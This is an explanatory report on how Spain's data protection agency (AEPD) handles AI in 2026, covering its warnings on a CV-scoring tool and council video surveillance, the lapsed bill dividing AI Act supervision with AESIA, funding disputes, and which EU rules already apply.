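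### Training data and international standards

The AEPD's president, Cotino, called for clear rules on training data at a meeting in Madrid in May 2026, according to Ecija's *The AEPD requests "clear" regulations on the use of personal data* (2026). IAPP organised the meeting with Ecija, Google and a Spanish compliance association. apd.cat's *The AEPD warns in Madrid that AI demands more human control* (2026) reported that he directed the request at the EU.

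Cotino's request is understandable, because the EDPB's 2024 opinion leaves regulators to judge most training case by case, so developers can't be sure in advance that their safeguards will be enough. Clearer rules could help both developers and the people whose data they use, but that depends on what the rules allow. A broad permission to train on public data, for example, would be clear but might not help those people. The request does not change the law, and the AEPD cannot create an EU-wide rule on its own.

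He also argued that AI will need more human control but that supervision will have to be automated. In its February guidance, the AEPD likewise wants organisations that automate their work to automate the monitoring at least as much.

The agency also works on AI through the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, whose permanent secretariat it provides. In November 2026 the network approved international standards on AI and personal data, according to the AEPD's *La Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos aprueba unos Estándares internacionales pioneros* (2026).

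### The warnings of September and October 2026

In autumn 2026 the AEPD announced formal warnings in three cases, one to a company and two to town councils. All three concerned systems that were not yet in use, so the agency did not find that anyone had broken the law.

A company was planning an AI tool to analyse CVs, score candidates and possibly rank them for new jobs and internal moves. It had already told its staff about the tool. According to the AEPD's *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA en el análisis* (2026), the company must assess the risks to candidates and employees and adopt suitable safeguards. If the risk could be high, it must carry out an impact assessment before it starts. It must also explain clearly how it uses people's data and what part the tool plays in the evaluation.

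The company said that a person would make the final decision. The AEPD replied that this person must be able to assess the score critically and reach their own decision, as El Derecho's *La AEPD recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA en análisis de CV* (2026) reported. Whether Article 22 applies depends on how the tool works and how much the person contributes in practice. For instance, a recruiter who sees only the twenty highest-ranked candidates has no real say over the others.

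Royal Decree 723/2026 came into force on 5 October, twelve days after the agency announced this warning. It requires companies to tell employees in writing about automated systems, and to explain the criteria and operating rules of those that influence decisions on matters such as pay, hours, promotion or dismissal. Existing employees can ask for this information, and the company has 30 working days to answer, according to Rijo (2026), in *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms*. The decree covers employment relationships, so it should help staff seeking promotion more than rejected outside applicants, who still have their rights under the GDPR.

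The agency announced the two warnings to town councils on 6 October. One council's video surveillance project included facial detection or recognition. The other project would detect people and vehicles and let operators search for a person by clothing, hair, sex or age group, or with a photograph. The police could then find someone in many hours of recordings without having a name.

The AEPD (2026) told the councils that the availability of a technology does not justify using it. Each project needs a specific purpose, and the degree of intrusion must be necessary for that purpose and proportionate to it. The councils have to consider data protection when they buy, select and configure the system, since it may be hard to remove an intrusive function after they have paid for it. The agency accepted that AI can make video surveillance more effective and said that data protection law does not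 prohibit this use.

None of the warnings bans a project, but an organisation that ignored one would struggle to claim later that it did not know the risk. The AEPD published all three, so other employers and councils can see what it expects.

None of the three is clearly about generative AI. The surveillance systems would recognise and classify images, and the AEPD describes the CV tool only as AI that analyses and scores applications. It might use a language model, but the AEPD's objections would apply equally to an older scoring system.

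## How AI supervision is divided between the AEPD and AESIA

The AEPD warned the company that planned to score CVs because its tool would use personal data. The EU's AI Act also covers recruitment tools, and Spain's outgoing government wanted a different body, the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA) in A Coruña, to enforce the Act for those tools.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, resembles product safety law. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It allows "high-risk" systems, including recruitment tools, if they meet requirements such as documentation, accuracy and human oversight. For an ordinary chatbot, the main requirement is only that people know they are talking to a machine. Each member state must name market surveillance authorities to check AI systems and enforce the rules.

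The GDPR applies alongside the AI Act. An employer could breach the GDPR by giving candidates' data to a hiring tool without a legal basis, even if the tool met every technical requirement of the AI Act.

### Why some systems need an independent supervisor

The Spanish government created AESIA before the EU finished the AI Act in June 2024. It approved the agency's statute by Royal Decree 729/2023 of 22 August 2023. Spain was the first European country to have an AI supervision agency, according to La Moncloa's government slides, *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026).

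AESIA is a state agency attached to the digital ministry, which also promotes AI, whereas the AEPD takes no instructions from the government. The AI Act lets each country choose either kind of body to supervise most AI systems. However, Article 74(8) requires countries to assign supervision of high-risk systems used in law enforcement, border management, justice and democratic processes to a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. Those conditions come from Articles 41 to 44 of Directive 2016/680, the EU law on how police and criminal courts use personal data.

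The state uses many of these systems, often on people who cannot refuse. If an agency under a ministry supervised an AI system that assesses asylum seekers, the government would in effect be checking its own work.

### The Spanish bill

The Council of Ministers approved a first draft of the Spanish law in March 2025 and chose the urgent procedure (eSmartCity, 2025), but the bill took more than fourteen months to reach parliament. The government revised the draft during that time, and the AEPD commented on both versions. The Council approved the bill and sent it to Congress on 26 May 2026 (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2026).

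Congress published the text on 12 June, gave members until 30 June to propose amendments and sent it to the economy committee. Article 5 of the published text, Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), divides most of the work among three bodies:

- The AEPD would enforce the bans on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images, and on using biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions. Its high-risk systems would be those for migration, asylum and border control, including emotion recognition there, and those for remote biometric identification and biometric categorisation outside law enforcement, justice and elections.
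- AESIA would enforce the bans on harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, and emotion recognition at work or in education. Its high-risk systems would include those for critical infrastructure, education, employment and most essential services, as well as most other emotion recognition. It would also enforce the transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes.
- The Consejo General del Poder Judicial, the judiciary's governing council, would enforce the bans on predicting crimes from profiling alone and on most live facial recognition by police in public places. Its high-risk systems would be those for law enforcement and the administration of justice, including biometric ones.

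Under the bill, the AEPD would share its tasks with the regional data protection authorities, each within its own powers. The Bank of Spain and the securities regulator would supervise credit scoring, and the insurance directorate would supervise pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance. Existing product regulators would check AI in the products they already supervise. AESIA would handle any case the law did not assign to another authority.

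Under this division, the same emotion-recognition software could have three different supervisors, depending on where it is used. AESIA would supervise it in a shop, the AEPD at a border post, and the judges' council in a police interview.

Elections are a weak point in the plan. Article 74(8) of the AI Act requires an independent supervisor for high-risk AI in democratic processes, but the bill gives these systems to AESIA. It would also have required AESIA to become a different type of public body within six months so that it could perform its new functions. The provision the bill cites for this change covers several types of body, only some of them independent, and the preamble does not specify which one AESIA would become. If AESIA stayed under a ministry, it is hard to see how the arrangement would meet the Act's conditions.

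### The government's case for many supervisors

In the bill's preamble, the government argued for decentralised supervision because AI systems are too varied for a single authority to have the necessary expertise. A banking supervisor, for example, already understands lending. The AI Act also points to existing authorities for regulated products and financial services.

AESIA would coordinate supervision and be Spain's single point of contact with the European Commission and other countries. It would provide a single entry point for complaints, so that people would not have to work out which authority was responsible, and it would have to forward each complaint within ten working days. The government also argued that the design would avoid duplicate structures and make better use of public resources.

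The case for a single window is reasonable, particularly for people who would struggle to tell whether a matter belongs to AESIA or the AEPD. The AEPD accepted the single window and asked the government to make it clearer. It objected to the idea that coordination could give AESIA power over an independent authority, and to the idea that the new work would cost nothing.

### What the work would cost

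In its impact assessment for the revised draft, the government put the budgetary cost at zero. It reasoned that supervisors could make agreements with AESIA for the more technical work, and that AESIA already had staff to do it.

In report 5/2026, the AEPD (2026) called this incompatible with Article 70(3) of the AI Act, which requires countries to give their authorities enough money, staff and equipment. Outside technical help would not cover handling complaints, recording incidents, withdrawing products, alerting the public or writing mandatory reports. The AEPD said it could not do the new work with its existing resources.

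For the first draft, the AEPD had estimated that it needed 3 million euros for a new AI unit with 31 posts and 7 support posts. It estimated that the extra tasks in the revised draft would cost another 450,000 euros, for seven more senior posts. The bill later gave some of the AEPD's tasks to the judges' council, so the second figure may be too high for the final version.

The bill's governance chapter provides no money for any of this, though it requires the authorities to report on their resources to the Commission every two years, which would reveal a shortage. With the AEPD already short of staff, unfunded AI work would probably have taken staff time away from its other cases.

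### Which objections the government accepted

The government changed the bill on most of the other points that the AEPD raised about its independence.

The revised draft would have let AESIA help other authorities process cases and possibly exercise public powers for them. The AEPD wanted an explicit exemption for independent authorities, since it would otherwise depend on a government agency to do its job. The bill has no such exemption, but it limits technical assistance to auxiliary tasks and allows AESIA to support the use of public powers only if this does not affect the other authority's independence or specialisation. Both kinds of help would require an agreement, so the AEPD could presumably decline, though it might have little choice if it had no money for its own staff.

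The draft also contained a stronger measure, under which AESIA would take over the work of an authority that reported a lack of resources. The AEPD pointed out that this applied only to certain product regulators and not to itself, a limit the bill keeps.

The draft would also have allowed AESIA to "promote, coordinate or adopt" whatever measures were necessary in response to serious incidents, even for systems that another authority supervised. The AEPD warned that both agencies might then order provisional measures for the same system. The government did not add the exemption that the AEPD wanted, but the bill no longer lets AESIA adopt measures, only propose, promote or coordinate them.

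The government had already agreed that decisions of the joint committee of supervisors would not bind independent authorities. The AEPD asked that AESIA's other coordination measures not bind them either. The bill instead reduces AESIA's general role to encouraging collaboration, and the committee's decisions still would not bind the AEPD or the judges' council. AESIA would still chair the committee and provide its secretariat.

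The draft would have created one anonymous reporting channel, run by AESIA. The AEPD objected that AESIA would in practice decide which tips led to a case and which reached the competent authority. It asked for independent authorities to have their own channels. The bill drops the central channel and relies on Spain's general whistleblower law. The independent authority for whistleblowers or its regional counterparts would protect people who report.

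The AEPD also obtained a change to the bill that prevents a directorate in the digital ministry from supervising and fining it as a "notified body". Companies normally use these private or public bodies to certify some high-risk systems, but the AI Act gives the role to the market surveillance authority, in this case the AEPD, when police, immigration or asylum authorities plan to use the system.

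The AEPD turned down some powers. The revised draft would have put it in charge of the bans on crime prediction and live facial recognition, and of high-risk law enforcement systems. It replied that these powers belonged with the authorities that supervise data used for judicial purposes, which are the judges' council and the public prosecutor's office. The bill assigns these powers to the judges' council. This is somewhat awkward because police use much of this technology outside court proceedings, where the AEPD usually supervises their use of personal data.

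The AI Act lets each country decide whether police may use live facial recognition in exceptional cases, and under what rules. The AEPD noticed that Spain's draft law set penalties for using it without authorisation but did not explain how police could get that authorisation. It suggested adding the rules or removing the penalties. Article 1 of the bill, which lists what the law regulates, still does not include an authorisation procedure.

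In June 2026, ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported that the published bill, even with these changes, worried the AEPD.

### The bill lapses

Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez called an early election on 5 October 2026, and the bill lapsed when parliament dissolved (González Senosiain, *La IA ya no está en el horizonte*, 2026). More than 300 other measures lapsed with it. They must be reintroduced before parliament can debate them again, according to Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026).

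The election on 29 November gave the conservative Partido Popular and the far-right Vox a large joint majority (Flores, Gutiérrez and Galán, 2026, *Claves del 29N*). The Partido Popular's leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, still needed Congress to elect him prime minister (Kobelinsky, 2026, *El PP ganó las elecciones en España y suma mayoría con Vox*). The next government can revive the bill or write a different one, but it cannot drop the matter, because the AI Act required Spain to designate its authorities by August 2025.

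It is doubtful whether anyone in Spain can currently impose a fine under the AI Act. The government wrote in the bill's preamble that only a law can define infringements, set penalties and assign the power to impose them, and on 18 November 2026 Público's *La IA irrumpe en la campaña del 29N sin una ley estatal* noted that Spain still lacked one. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) nevertheless reported that AESIA had been able to impose fines of up to 35 million euros since August 2025, when the AI Act's rules on penalties took effect.

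The AEPD can still use the GDPR in the meantime. If a company scraped photographs from the web to build a facial recognition database, the AEPD could investigate and fine it for misusing personal data, without relying on the AI Act's ban.

### Which AI Act rules already apply

The delay matters less for high-risk systems because the EU has postponed many of the rules for them. The AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and its obligations for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Most of the remaining rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

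The EU then amended the timetable through its "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify its digital laws. *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* (de la Serna, 2026) reports that new transparency duties took effect in August 2026 as planned, but the protections against AI tools used in employment and migration did not. The Commission had originally proposed, in November 2025, that these protections take effect no later than December 2027.

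Job applicants therefore have to rely on the GDPR for now, including its limits on automated decisions. Much of the AEPD's planned work on border systems also has to rely on the GDPR for now. Even after the rules apply, the bill would have allowed only reprimands and corrective measures against public bodies, so the AEPD could not have fined a border force that misused AI.

### Three systems and their supervisors

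The table shows who would supervise three systems. For the hiring tool and the border system, the last column follows the lapsed bill.

| System | Personal data | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT | Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads cross-border cases against OpenAI; the AEPD takes part as an authority concerned | The European Commission's AI Office |
| A tool that a Spanish company uses to rank job applicants | The AEPD | AESIA |
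| A system that Spanish border officials use to assess travellers | The AEPD | The AEPD |

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which the bill leaves outside its scope. Article 75 of the AI Act also gives it powers over chatbots made by the developer of the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. A Spanish bank that built a customer service chatbot on OpenAI's model would have different supervisors. The AEPD would oversee the bank's use of customers' data, and AESIA would check that customers knew they were talking to a machine.

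The AEPD and AESIA would most need to cooperate on the hiring tool. A rejected applicant might complain to the AEPD that nobody explained the score, while AESIA examined whether the developer had tested the tool properly. The bill would require AESIA to ask for the AEPD's opinion before making a decision that could affect the AEPD's powers. The AEPD would have ten working days to reply, which is very little time to assess a complex model. The bill also included rules to prevent two authorities from punishing the same conduct.

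### Cooperation so far

The AEPD has taken part in Spain's AI sandbox, which the government set up by Royal Decree 817/2023 so that developers could test AI systems under official supervision before putting them on the market. The AI Act requires countries to involve data protection authorities when a sandbox handles personal data.

The revised draft would have required an opinion from AESIA before another authority could create its own sandbox. The AEPD objected to this too. The bill would have let the AEPD create a sandbox within its area of competence and simply report it through AESIA. The AEPD also plans an AI laboratory.

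The EDPB and the European Commission said in 2025 that they were preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, but no final version appears to have come out by early December 2026. Such guidelines could help organisations that have to satisfy both laws. For instance, a public body that buys a high-risk system may need to assess the system's effects on data protection under the GDPR and on fundamental rights under the AI Act. Knowing how much of one assessment it could reuse in the other would save work.
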